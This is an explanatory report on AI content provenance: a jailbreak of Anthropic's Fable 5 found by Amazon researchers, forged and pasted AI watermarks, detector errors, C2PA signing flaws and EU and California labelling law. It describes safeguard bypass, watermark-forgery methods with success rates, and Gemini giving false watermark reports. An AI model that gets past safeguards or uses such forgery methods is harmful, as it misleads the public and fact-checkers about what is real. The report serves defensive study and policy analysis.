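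Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned the exploit code. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

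As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It argues that Amazon's method got answers to requests within this margin but didn't reach the dangerous abilities the margin was meant to protect. The tests on other models are good evidence that these answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what the method might have produced with a harder target, although Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities.

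The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

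Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back. Its relations with the government were already poor. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after a disagreement about military uses of Claude, and Anthropic had filed two lawsuits over the label (The Hacker News, 2026). That doesn't establish that the dispute influenced the directive.

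Nobody has reported an attack that used Amazon's method. The documented harm came from the response to the method. Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks, then got a version that refused more of their legitimate work. Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic proposed its four-factor grading scheme in the post that announced the model's return.

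### Why nobody can count harmful jailbreaks

Companies publish some figures on misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. This count includes only the accounts that one company caught. One criminal can open many accounts, and a careful one may avoid detection.

Accounts can also be banned for misuse that involved no jailbreak. Criminals need databases sorted and web pages built, and a model may do this work without being tricked because the requests look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation with more than 20 targets and several thefts by suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Anthropic warns that it chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't be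 used to estimate typical misuse.

In one of the thefts, the attackers stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider sees such requests coming from a paying customer's account, so account bans are a less dependable defence.

Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities without permission, none of the misuse in that report involved Fable or Mythos models. This may be because their safeguards work. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic can't report misuse it failed to notice. Nobody has a comparable view of how downloaded models are misused, because people can run them on their own computers without a provider watching.

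### Logos pasted onto real videos

In 2025, the technology site Lifehacker reported that some people were removing Sora's logo from generated videos while others were adding it to real ones. Viewers therefore couldn't be sure whether a video was real or fake by checking for the logo. According to AARP, OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, but people can keep adding its logo to videos after the app is gone.

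Even a genuine logo needs checking. Annie Lab's *False* examines an eight-second clip with a Veo logo, in which a motorcyclist seems to vanish into a flooded pothole behind a television reporter in Mexico City. The fact-checkers confirmed that the logo was accurate in two ways. They ran Google's SynthID detector on a screen recording and found the invisible watermark, and they traced the clip to a TikTok account whose owner had posted it with a caption mentioning Veo.

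Pasting an AI generator's logo onto a real video is probably the easiest way to discredit it. This takes no knowledge of watermarking, and most viewers will never run a detector. No one knows how often it has worked, since a person who scrolls past real footage of a crime because of a logo has no reason to report the mistake.

### Real photographs that a detector flagged

Two weeks after Google opened its SynthID site to everyone, Full Fact reported that the detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the pictures said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation, and it began returning "Unsure" as well as yes or no.

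Full Fact calls the pictures only "apparently real". The politicians' denials are useful evidence but not proof, since an assistant or a phone app might have retouched a picture without the politician knowing. In that case, the watermark could be genuine even though the scene was real. Google's decision to change its detector makes a plain false positive more likely. The five cases don't establish an error rate, because nobody has published how many genuine photographs the site had passed correctly.

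"Unsure" is a more accurate answer for a doubtful picture, but it doesn't clear the person who posted it. An opponent can still say that even Google's detector couldn't confirm the photograph was real. The change may also help people hide that a picture was generated, if generated pictures with damaged watermarks now get the same answer.

Errors can also arise after the detector has finished, as when Gemini mixed up SynthID results within a chat. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, traced that fault for Lead Stories by uploading real and generated files to four separate chats in different orders. Each time, Gemini repeated the first file's result when he asked about the second. It therefore reported a watermark in a real photograph if the user had checked a generated one first, and no watermark in a generated video checked after an unmarked picture. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files.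 Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the outlet confirmed this in its own tests.

That fault may not explain the inconsistent answers Gemini gave The Intercept in January about the White House's picture of an activist's arrest. Gemini at first reported signs of manipulation with Google's AI tools, but in the third test it reported that the picture was not made with Google's AI. The picture had been altered, so a reader who asked at the wrong moment could have taken it for an authentic one.

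### The Getty marks that a model drew

Image generators sometimes add fictitious watermarks to their pictures. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, made by the London company Stability AI, occasionally produced pictures with garbled Getty Images or iStock logos across them. The training data included many watermarked photographs from those agencies, so the model learned to reproduce the logo as a common feature of such pictures, like a podium at a press conference.

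The High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that some of the watermarks generated by Stability AI's model infringed Getty's trade marks, but called her findings historic and extremely limited in scope. They concerned particular examples from early versions of the model, and she could not conclude that the problem had been widespread. There was no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had produced such a watermark with later versions in ordinary use.

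Getty lost its larger argument that the model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. In December 2025 it received permission to appeal that ruling, which concerns copyright and not the watermarks.

The main victim of fictitious watermarks was Getty, whose name appeared on pictures it had nothing to do with. A clear copy of its logo could also mislead viewers, who associate Getty with real press photographs and might therefore trust an invented scene. Most people would probably notice that a garbled logo was odd.

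### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to deny something true. Chesney and Citron (2019) called this the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is fake. Axios reports that on the day Sora's new app came out, people joked online that they would never again believe anything they saw there.

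A detector can make such a denial look scientific. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, describes a real video of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café. Hive, a tool that judges content by its appearance, rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users presented the result as proof that Netanyahu had been killed. Comparisons with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the tool. No watermark was involved, but a false SynthID result could be used the same way, and it would carry Google's name.

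*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the best research on the size of the effect. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, sometimes followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but made little difference among those who had watched a video of it.

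This suggests that video was still fairly hard to deny at the time. That may have changed, because the experiments came before the realistic video generators of 2025 and 2026. The politicians in the experiments also had only their own word to support their denials. An obvious next experiment would test whether a denial works better with a detector's result attached, and there seems to be no published answer yet.

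### Watermarks that exposed a fake

Genuine watermarks have also prevented some harm. Mitch McConnell entered hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026, and a fake picture of him in a hospital bed spread in July. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the picture's SynthID watermark survived screenshots on several platforms, so Snopes could find it. Without it, the fact-checkers would have had to prove that the scene never happened, when McConnell had been largely out of public view for weeks.

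The British fact-checker Full Fact had a similar success in September. Its *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID watermark to show that a picture of the home secretary came from OpenAI's tools. Full Fact published its findings about the five politicians' photographs seven weeks later. Both results can be right, since even a good detector makes some mistakes.

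Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, produced with the University of Westminster, studied 112 pieces of false content that AI had made or altered, from January 2025 to March 2026. Watermarks provided the strongest evidence of origin and appeared in 36 of them, about a third. The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 could cause specific real-world harm. Popularity was a poor guide to potential harm. More than half of the pieces with over a million views had little potential for harm, while a much less popular fake video of an MP changing parties came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

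These 112 cases are a sample of what fact-checkers chose to investigate, so they can't show how common AI fakes are. The study also covers only content that AI made or altered, so it excludes genuine photographs that people dismissed because of a pasted logo or a false positive. Nobody seems to keep a similar record of those.

The known successes in forging invisible watermarks, such as the attack on Amazon's detector, have been in laboratories. Propagandists have had little need for such forgeries while a pasted logo or a bare denial is enough. However, a good forgery would be hard to recognise because the detector would return the same result as for a genuine mark. Investigators would usually need the original file or the provider's records to discover it. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence that such forgeries are not yet common, but much weaker evidence that there have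 been none.

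## What makes a watermark or a signed label hard to forge?

A watermark is harder to forge if its detector checks more than whether the hidden pattern is present. Researchers have built such watermarks but have so far tested them only in the laboratory. A signed label is even harder to forge, because only the holder of a secret key can sign. However, fake content can still receive a valid signature. In 2025, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated picture of a dog flying a plane.

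### Four keys, of which exactly one may fire

Forgers who learn a text watermark from many examples benefit when the provider uses the same key every time. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) remove that benefit without changing the watermark itself. The provider keeps a small set of secret keys, say four, and for each request, software picks one at random to mark the answer.

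The detector later tests a text for the patterns of all four keys. If it finds none, it reports that the text isn't the provider's. If it finds exactly one, it accepts the text as genuine. If it finds two or more, it reports a forgery, because a genuine answer has only one key's pattern.

A forger who collects 10,000 answers gets about 2,500 marked with each key and can't see which are which. A model trained on all of them learns a mixture of four patterns, and the better it reproduces the mixture, the more keys its texts set off. Suppose a forged text sets off each of *r* keys with probability *p*, independently of the others. The detector accepts it with probability

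P(exactly one key fires) = r · p · (1 − p)^(r − 1)

With one key, a forger who reaches *p* = 0.9 succeeds 90% of the time. With four keys, the same forger succeeds only 0.4% of the time, while a less skilled one with *p* = 0.05 succeeds 17% of the time. The success rate with four keys peaks at 42%, when *p* = 1/4, and collecting more examples can't raise it further. This limit holds only if all the keys are equally likely to fire and fire independently, which Aremu and colleagues assume rather than prove.

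They tested the idea on versions of the green and red method. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector accepted it and the text was harmful.

| How the forger learned the watermark | One key | Four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the green words, best case for the forger | 87% | 15% |
| Estimating the green words, a harder version to learn | 75% | 26% |
| Training a copy on marked answers, first set of requests | 82% | 6% |
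| Training a copy on marked answers, second set | 74% | 1% |

In the study, forgers' success rate fell from 87% to 15% in one attack and from 74% to 1% in another. The headline claim of a fall from as much as 87% to as little as 1% combines figures from the two attacks. Adding keys helps further. In a test with a larger model, forgers succeeded 21% of the time against four keys and 12% against eight.

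Each extra key adds another chance of a false positive, so the detector has to be stricter with every key. To keep the total false positive rate at 1% with four keys, it can allow each key only about 0.25%. This made it miss up to 3% of genuine texts, compared with none when there was one key. The method makes a watermark neither easier nor harder to remove. A strong paraphrasing attack removed one watermark from 90% of texts with one key and from 88% with four.

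Forgers can get around the method by sorting their examples by key. Aremu and colleagues found that forgeries succeeded up to 65% of the time when the attacker's examples were labelled with the right key. Attackers without labels who grouped similar texts together reached 62% against a watermark whose green words never change. They reached 45% against one whose green words depend on the surrounding text, when they knew how the provider had set it up. Without that knowledge, they succeeded 1% of the time or less with 5,000 examples per key, though one version of the attack reached 35% with only 1,000. A provider would need to choose the underlying watermark carefully to get the protection in the table.

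The method also assumes that forgers can't use the detector. If 15% of forgeries pass, someone with access to a yes-or-no detector needs about seven tries on average to find one that does. The method can't stop a forger who copies the mark from a single picture or changes a few words in a genuine answer, because each case involves only one key.

A "forged" verdict can also be unfair. If someone asks a chatbot five questions and pastes the answers into one document, the text may match several watermark keys even though nobody forged anything. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting that the text needs review instead of accusing anyone of forgery.

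### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

Tripwire-WM, which *Reject and Report* introduced in November 2026, is meant for the forger who has a single marked picture. It extends semantic watermarks, the kind that developers build into a generator's starting noise. That noise is a long list of numbers, each with a sign (plus or minus) and a size. The PRC watermark uses the signs and leaves the sizes random. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to record what the picture shows:

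1. The generator makes a draft picture from the marked noise.
2. A neural network, which the provider keeps secret, reduces the draft to a 128-bit code that describes its content.
3. Software writes this code into the sizes, with a lot of error correction, and the generator makes the final picture from the result.
4. The detector estimates the noise of any picture it checks, reads the code, and compares it with a new code computed from the picture itself.

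If a forger copies the mark from a generated picture of a diving cat onto a photograph of the moon landing, the code for the cat is copied too. The detector finds a valid watermark with a code that doesn't fit the photograph, so it rejects the photograph and reports a forgery. It can also identify for the provider which picture the mark was copied from. With an ordinary watermark, a failed forgery looks like any unmarked photograph, so the provider never learns of the attempt.

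The table compares Tripwire-WM against SemBind, an earlier method that also ties the mark to the content, and against no defence. The forger has the provider's own generator, which is the hardest case for the defender. The ranges cover two watermarks and two sets of prompts.

| | No defence | SemBind | Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine marked pictures accepted | 99.7–100% | 99.5–100% | 99.0–99.6% |
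| Real photographs with a copied mark accepted | 99–100% | 9–55% | 0% |
| New pictures with a copied mark accepted | 92–97% | 17–61% | 1–13% |
| Forged photographs reported as forged | none | none | 100% |
| Forged new pictures reported as forged | none | none | 78–94% |

The 0% is based on 100 forged photographs in each setting, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would still be a large improvement.

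Forged new pictures passed the detector most often when they resembled the picture the mark came from. The code can distinguish a dog from a cat, but not one dog from another. A forger who starts with a generated picture of a man at a podium could replace him with a particular politician, and the detector might well accept it. This gap is serious because such forgeries are among the most damaging.

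Tripwire-WM makes the watermark only slightly less robust. After compression, blurring and similar changes, the detector still accepted at least 85.5% of genuine pictures, at most 3.1 percentage points fewer than it would have accepted using the watermark alone. It wrongly reported no more than 1% of them as forged. When the detector can read the watermark but not the code, it rejects the picture as "unverified" rather than reporting it as forged.

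The drawbacks are mostly practical. Making each picture twice raises the time from 3 seconds to 6. Checking a picture takes about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent estimating the noise, a step any semantic watermark requires. The secret network also must not leak. When the researchers gave a forger a copy, up to 82.6% of the forgeries passed. An extra check stopped all of these, but nobody has tested it against a forger who knows about it.

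### Putting a signature inside the watermark

With the watermarks described so far, whoever runs the detector holds secrets that would help a forger. A digital signature avoids this. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the content, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code but can't make a new one. Developers have tried hiding such signatures inside watermarks, and have had to decide what the signature should cover.

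One option is to sign the exact content. Bileve, a text watermark, hides a signature of the generated words in the text. If the watermark is present but the signature fails, the detector reports tampering. This would catch the edit that turned "widely acknowledged as good" into "widely acknowledged as bad", which most text detectors miss. But correcting a spelling mistake would also break the signature, so the reader learns that something changed but not whether the change matters. *Reject and Report* adds that Bileve alters how the model chooses its words, so the marked text no longer follows the model's normal probabilities.

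The other option is to sign a separate message, such as the provider's name, and hide it in the picture. Gaussian Shading++, one of the two watermarks that Tripwire-WM extends, can do this. Because the signature doesn't depend on the picture, it survives editing, but it also stays valid when a forger moves the whole watermark to another picture.

A signature on the exact content becomes invalid after any edit, while a signature on a message can be copied onto other content. Tripwire-WM's loose description of the content is a compromise between the two, so it survives blurring but can't distinguish between two dogs.

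### What a C2PA check does

C2PA manifests sign the exact content, and keep the signature in the file's metadata instead of hiding it in the picture. According to Young and colleagues, a check has three steps:

1. The checking software looks for a signed manifest in the file.
2. It checks the signature, and whether the signer has a valid certificate that appears on a trust list of approved signers.
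3. It computes a hash of the file and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

A signed label contains a "hard" hash of the file, which changes if the file changes at all. A match makes it practically certain that the file is the one somebody signed. The check has no threshold to set and no error rate like a watermark detector's. A forger has to steal a private key or get someone who has one to sign the wrong thing.

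However, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that saving the file in another format breaks the match between the manifest and the file, even if the picture looks identical. The standard also allows looser links between a manifest and a picture, through a soft hash or a watermark. These survive conversion, but an attacker may be able to construct a different picture that matches.

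A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed with a particular key, but the record may still be false. Canon, which began offering a C2PA system to news organisations in May 2026, warns that the signed date comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. People can also sign a record years after the file was made, and put whatever they like in the record. A fraudster might obtain a certificate in a name that looks like a newspaper's if the people who run the trust list don't notice.

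Where a label is signed also greatly affects how hard it is to forge. A company that signs on its own servers can guard the key and the software that uses it. The owner of an ordinary computer controls every program on it, and Young and colleagues warn that an unauthorised program could use the key to sign false records even if it can't extract the key. Phones are easier to protect. Since 2025 the coalition behind C2PA has run a programme that certifies products, and version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate include the signing device's security level. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, there was no guidance on how to explain these levels to viewers.

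### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera to protect people from falsified pictures. Eight days later it confirmed a fault that Adam Horshack, who owned the camera, had found. The camera's multiple-exposure function, which merges several shots into one, would accept a picture from a camera without C2PA and sign the merged result. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he did not have to crack the camera's cryptography.

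Horshack then had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen, and it passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signature and hash worked as designed, but the camera had signed picture data that its sensor never recorded.

Nikon announced on 5 September that it had suspended the service. This stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect those already in cameras. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reports that Nikon then told its users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon could hardly revoke only the misused certificates, because a certificate doesn't show whether its owner has used the multiple-exposure trick, so honest photographers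 lost theirs too.

Revocation protects viewers only if the site they use checks which certificates are still valid. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites kept accepting the falsified pictures. Nikon had no control over those sites. A watermark has a similar problem when its key leaks, but a company that runs the only detector can at least change it without relying on anyone else.

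Other camera makers are trying to check what is in front of the lens. On 2 December 2026, Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers. The service uses depth measurements taken with the photograph to confirm that the subject was a solid object and not a screen or a print. It works with ten camera models and doesn't cover video, according to Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026). The service doesn't guarantee that the scene is true, since a staged scene also has depth. Depth measurements can help detect a photographed screen, but the flying pug reached the Nikon as a file, so stopping that attack depends on how well the camera protects its data between the sensor and the signature.

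Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* states that high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the record. Microsoft wants cameras to sign it inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that other software on the device can't tamper with.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A manifest can mislead even if every device works properly, because C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that an AI made the picture. Nemecek and colleagues used this gap to create what they call an Integrity Clash, a file with a valid manifest that presents it as human-made and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made.

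They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta that holds 256 bits. From these they made seven sets of 500 files, or 3,500 in total:

- one set with neither a watermark nor a manifest
- one with the watermark only
- one with the watermark and an honest manifest, which declared that an AI had created the picture
- one with the watermark and a misleading manifest, which described the picture as edited in a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin
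- three more with the misleading manifest, on pictures that the researchers had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot

They then uploaded one picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. With the honest manifest, the site reported that the picture was AI-generated. With the misleading one, it reported a human edit and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. A certificate from an approved program would remove the warning. Nemecek and colleagues think that opening a watermarked AI picture in Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it could have the same effect, but they didn't test this.

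Their remedy is to read both signals and compare them:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not found | No information |
| No | Found | Signs of AI, but no record to compare |
| Yes | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, declares AI | Found | The signals agree |
| Yes, doesn't declare AI | Found | The signals contradict each other |

The joint check classified all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory signals. It counted the watermark as present if the detector read at least 75% of the bits correctly. The detector averaged 50.2% on unmarked pictures, about what guessing would give, and never fell below 90.2% on marked pictures, even after the edits. With a gap that wide, the 75% threshold was very unlikely to misclassify a file, so the perfect score mostly reflects a strong watermark and mild editing. If an attacker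 removes the watermark first, no watermark contradicts the misleading manifest, and Nemecek and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a file whose manifest and watermark contradict each other.

The test also included no real photographs. The researchers call a file with contradictory signals an "authenticated fake", but a forged watermark on a real photograph could produce the same contradiction. The forger would have to sign the photograph again, because adding the watermark changes the file so that it no longer matches the original hash. The joint check would then misclassify a real photograph as fake. A contradiction is a good reason to investigate a file, but it doesn't show which signal is wrong.

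### Sixty combinations, twenty worth showing

Young and colleagues at Microsoft worked out which combinations of signals justify telling the public anything. They considered an AI product that protects each picture in three ways. It attaches a manifest and keeps a copy on a server, adds a watermark with a number that points to the stored copy, and stores a soft hash that also points to that copy.

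Each check can succeed, fail or break down in several ways, and Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results. They rate 20 as high confidence and 28 as low or lowest. In the other 12, nothing can be asserted about the file's origin. All 20 come from two situations:

- The file has a manifest that passes all the steps of the C2PA check (16 combinations).
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file (4 combinations).

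The second situation helps when somebody has stripped the manifest from a file or replaced it with a false one. It also makes the watermark much less useful to a forger, because a watermark copied onto another picture leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match the picture, so the forgery never gets a high-confidence result. The soft hash isn't necessary for any of the 20, because different pictures can share one.

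High confidence here means confidence that the file is the one somebody signed and that the record hasn't changed. Young and colleagues vouch that the record is true only when the file was generated and signed on secure servers and the signer is a trusted company such as Microsoft.

They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that investigators get separate access to the weaker ones. One reason is the reversal attack, in which someone uses a trivial AI edit to discredit a real photograph. A tool that reads the full manifest, not just the watermark, could show the original and highlight the corner that changed, so viewers could judge the edit for themselves.

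The drawback is that most files get no verdict, and Young and colleagues expect this to continue until C2PA is more widespread. The hash also has to match exactly, which rules out screenshots and recompressed copies, the forms in which pictures usually spread. Under Microsoft's rule, an ordinary viewer who checked a screenshot of the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell would have seen nothing and had to wait for the fact-checkers, even though the SynthID watermark had survived.

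Young and colleagues warn that once labels are common, people may distrust anything without one, including a video of an atrocity that a witness filmed on a phone that can't sign its recordings. They suggest that tools might then have to report explicitly when they can't determine a file's origin.

Even a valid manifest is of little use if the platform hides it. When the researchers posted a signed AI picture on five social networks, LinkedIn displayed its credentials automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label after the user disclosed that the picture was AI-generated, and someone trying to deceive people has no reason to do so.

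Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in making C2PA the default, though its report openly describes the standard's weaknesses. The report's procedure still has a gap, because it stops once a manifest passes, without checking the watermark. If an approved program signed one of Nemecek and colleagues' misleading manifests, the procedure would classify the file as a human edit with high confidence. Young and colleagues' list, which they don't claim is exhaustive, doesn't include the case of a valid manifest contradicted by a watermark.

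The joint check would close this gap for watermarks that the checking tool can read. A tool run by one company may not have access to another company's detector, so a picture from a competitor's generator could still pass. The tool's designers would also have to decide what to tell the public when the manifest and the watermark contradict each other, since either could be false.

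## Do laws on AI labelling deal with forged labels?

Laws on AI labelling only partly deal with forged labels. The EU's rules require AI companies to consider forgery when they design and test their marks, while California's robustness standard concerns only removal. Both laws mainly regulate the companies that make or use AI tools. Someone who pastes an AI logo onto a real video with ordinary editing software doesn't seem to break either law, though they might break others, such as those on fraud or defamation.

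| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with over a million monthly users |
| Types of content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Standard | Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
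| Free detector | Yes, though companies may restrict it for text | Yes |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

Similar rules exist or are emerging in China, India and South Korea, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

### Dates and fines

Shortly before the rules took effect, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) extended the deadline for companies to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. The new deadline, 2 December, has only just passed, so there has been little time for enforcement. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that the law also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems'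 output inside it.

For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could have to pay up to €3 billion. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules when one company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. National authorities enforce them in all other cases, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) explains.

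The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also postponed the start of the state's law, from January to August 2026. Its penalties are much smaller than the EU's. The business adviser Enterprise DNA (2026) calculates that a company without the required detector would commit 30 violations in a month and owe $150,000. Over a full year, the penalties would total about $1.8 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

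### Forgery in the European rules

Article 50(2) doesn't mention forgery. In guidelines on its requirements dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as the ability to distinguish a provider's AI content from other content under varying conditions, including "adversarial attacks". A detector that accepts a forged watermark on a real photograph fails to make that distinction, so the definition covers forgery as well as removal.

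The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is more explicit. Companies that sign it agree to assess how well their marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and to measure whether their systems can detect when somebody has altered a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". About 190 companies and organisations, including Google, had signed by the end of July. Companies that don't sign must show authorities that their own measures are adequate, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

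However, the code sets no maximum success rate for forgeries. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own tests, and they decide which attacks are plausible. A company that tests only clumsy forgeries could report a very good result.

Companies also don't have to adopt the strongest defences researchers have proposed, because the "state of the art" under the guidelines does not necessarily include experimental research. Tripwire-WM, the watermark that reveals a forgery when its hidden description doesn't fit the picture, is probably not included yet because researchers have tested it only in the laboratory. Companies would have to reconsider it if it became established.

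For most images, video and audio, the code requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Young and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that the watermark point to the signed metadata, but the code doesn't require this. A forger who copies only the watermark could therefore get a positive result.

Two other provisions could help forgers:

- **Signing keys.** Companies must keep the private keys for their signatures secret, except where the product makes this impossible, for example when it runs on the customer's own computer. Someone who extracts such a key could sign false records with it.
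- **Old watermarks.** A company that replaces its detector must make sure that the new one still recognises content marked earlier. This protects honest users, but if forgers have learned an old watermark, the company can't simply stop accepting it.

The code offers some protection against false reports of a watermark. People must be able to download a detector's result as a signed file that contains a hash of the content they checked, the time, and the detector's identity. A journalist could use this file to confirm that a claimed result came from the detector and was not invented by a chatbot or faked in a screenshot. The file would not reveal a false positive, because the detector would sign an incorrect result too.

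### Real photographs with genuine marks

The European rules lower the risk that a genuine AI mark will discredit a real photograph, because Article 50(2) doesn't require a mark when an AI tool only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. A witness who uses AI to brighten a photograph slightly may therefore have no AI watermark to explain in court.

Companies can still mark edits that this exception covers. The exception probably doesn't cover a witness who removes a passer-by, since the code gives object removal as an example of AI manipulation that companies should describe in the metadata. That description would help viewers understand what had changed, but it is optional, and a screenshot would not preserve it.

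The code also allows detectors to show which part of a picture AI changed, but doesn't require it. Showing this would be the most useful protection against a reversal attack that relies on a trivial AI edit. A detector can comply by reporting only that AI generated or manipulated the content, which leaves viewers to guess how much of the picture is real.

### People who remove or forge marks

The code's rules on tampering apply to the companies that sign it and, through their terms of use, to their customers. Signatories must forbid people from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. They also agree not to sell or promote tools meant to circumvent machine-readable marks.

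These rules are better suited to removal than to forgery. A program that adds SynthID, Google's watermark, to a real photograph doesn't obviously circumvent a mark, because the photograph had none. The code also wouldn't have bound the independent developer who claimed in April 2026 that they could insert SynthID, unless they had signed it. For open-source models, the code only asks companies to state in the documentation that users shouldn't remove marks.

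The law's visible-label rules have a similar limit. Businesses and other professional users must label deepfakes, but Hamit notes that purely personal, non-professional use is outside the law's scope. A private individual who adds a false AI label to real footage without using AI isn't publishing a deepfake or using an AI system.

### California's focus on removal

California distinguishes between a "manifest disclosure", which people can see (and which is unrelated to a C2PA manifest), and a "latent disclosure", which is hidden. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires companies to put latent disclosures in content their systems create, but only to offer users manifest ones. A manifest disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The Decoder reports that the same standard applies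 to latent disclosures.

Resistance to removal is an odd standard to use alone, because a watermark can be very hard to remove and still be easy to forge. Pang and colleagues found that a robust text watermark survived edits that reversed the text's meaning. A company that improved its watermark only to resist removal might make forgery easier.

State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the original law, describes its effect more ambitiously. His office's *Senator Becker Announces California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Takes Effect* calls the required information "tamper-evident". Signed metadata fits that description, but a watermark that is hard to remove may not, since an ordinary detector wouldn't show that somebody had copied it to another picture.

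Forgery will matter more as California's other requirements take effect. From January 2027, large online platforms must check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must let users add a hidden mark to what they record, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes the plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying the labels prominently. Forgers would then have reason to copy both labels. The Nikon camera that signed a picture of a flying pug showed how false content can get the "real" label.

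The law could also change. In June 2026, legislators were considering a bill (SB 1000) that would have removed the visible-disclosure requirement and the million-user threshold, according to Enterprise DNA. In August, the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed the threshold in its guide, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

### Do the laws demand the impossible?

Microsoft's researchers think some laws require more than the technology can do. According to The Decoder, they argue that amateurs can remove visible marks, skilled attackers can strip invisible ones, and systems rushed out before they work well could make people distrust authentication altogether. Young and colleagues recommend raising legal expectations gradually as methods become ready for wide use.

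Read literally, both laws require only what is technically feasible. The European Commission's guidelines don't oblige companies to use a solution that nobody has developed or put on the market. But a company can't use its own lack of skill or money as an excuse, because the test is what is feasible in general. The Commission still takes a method's costs into account when it considers whether the benefits justify using it.

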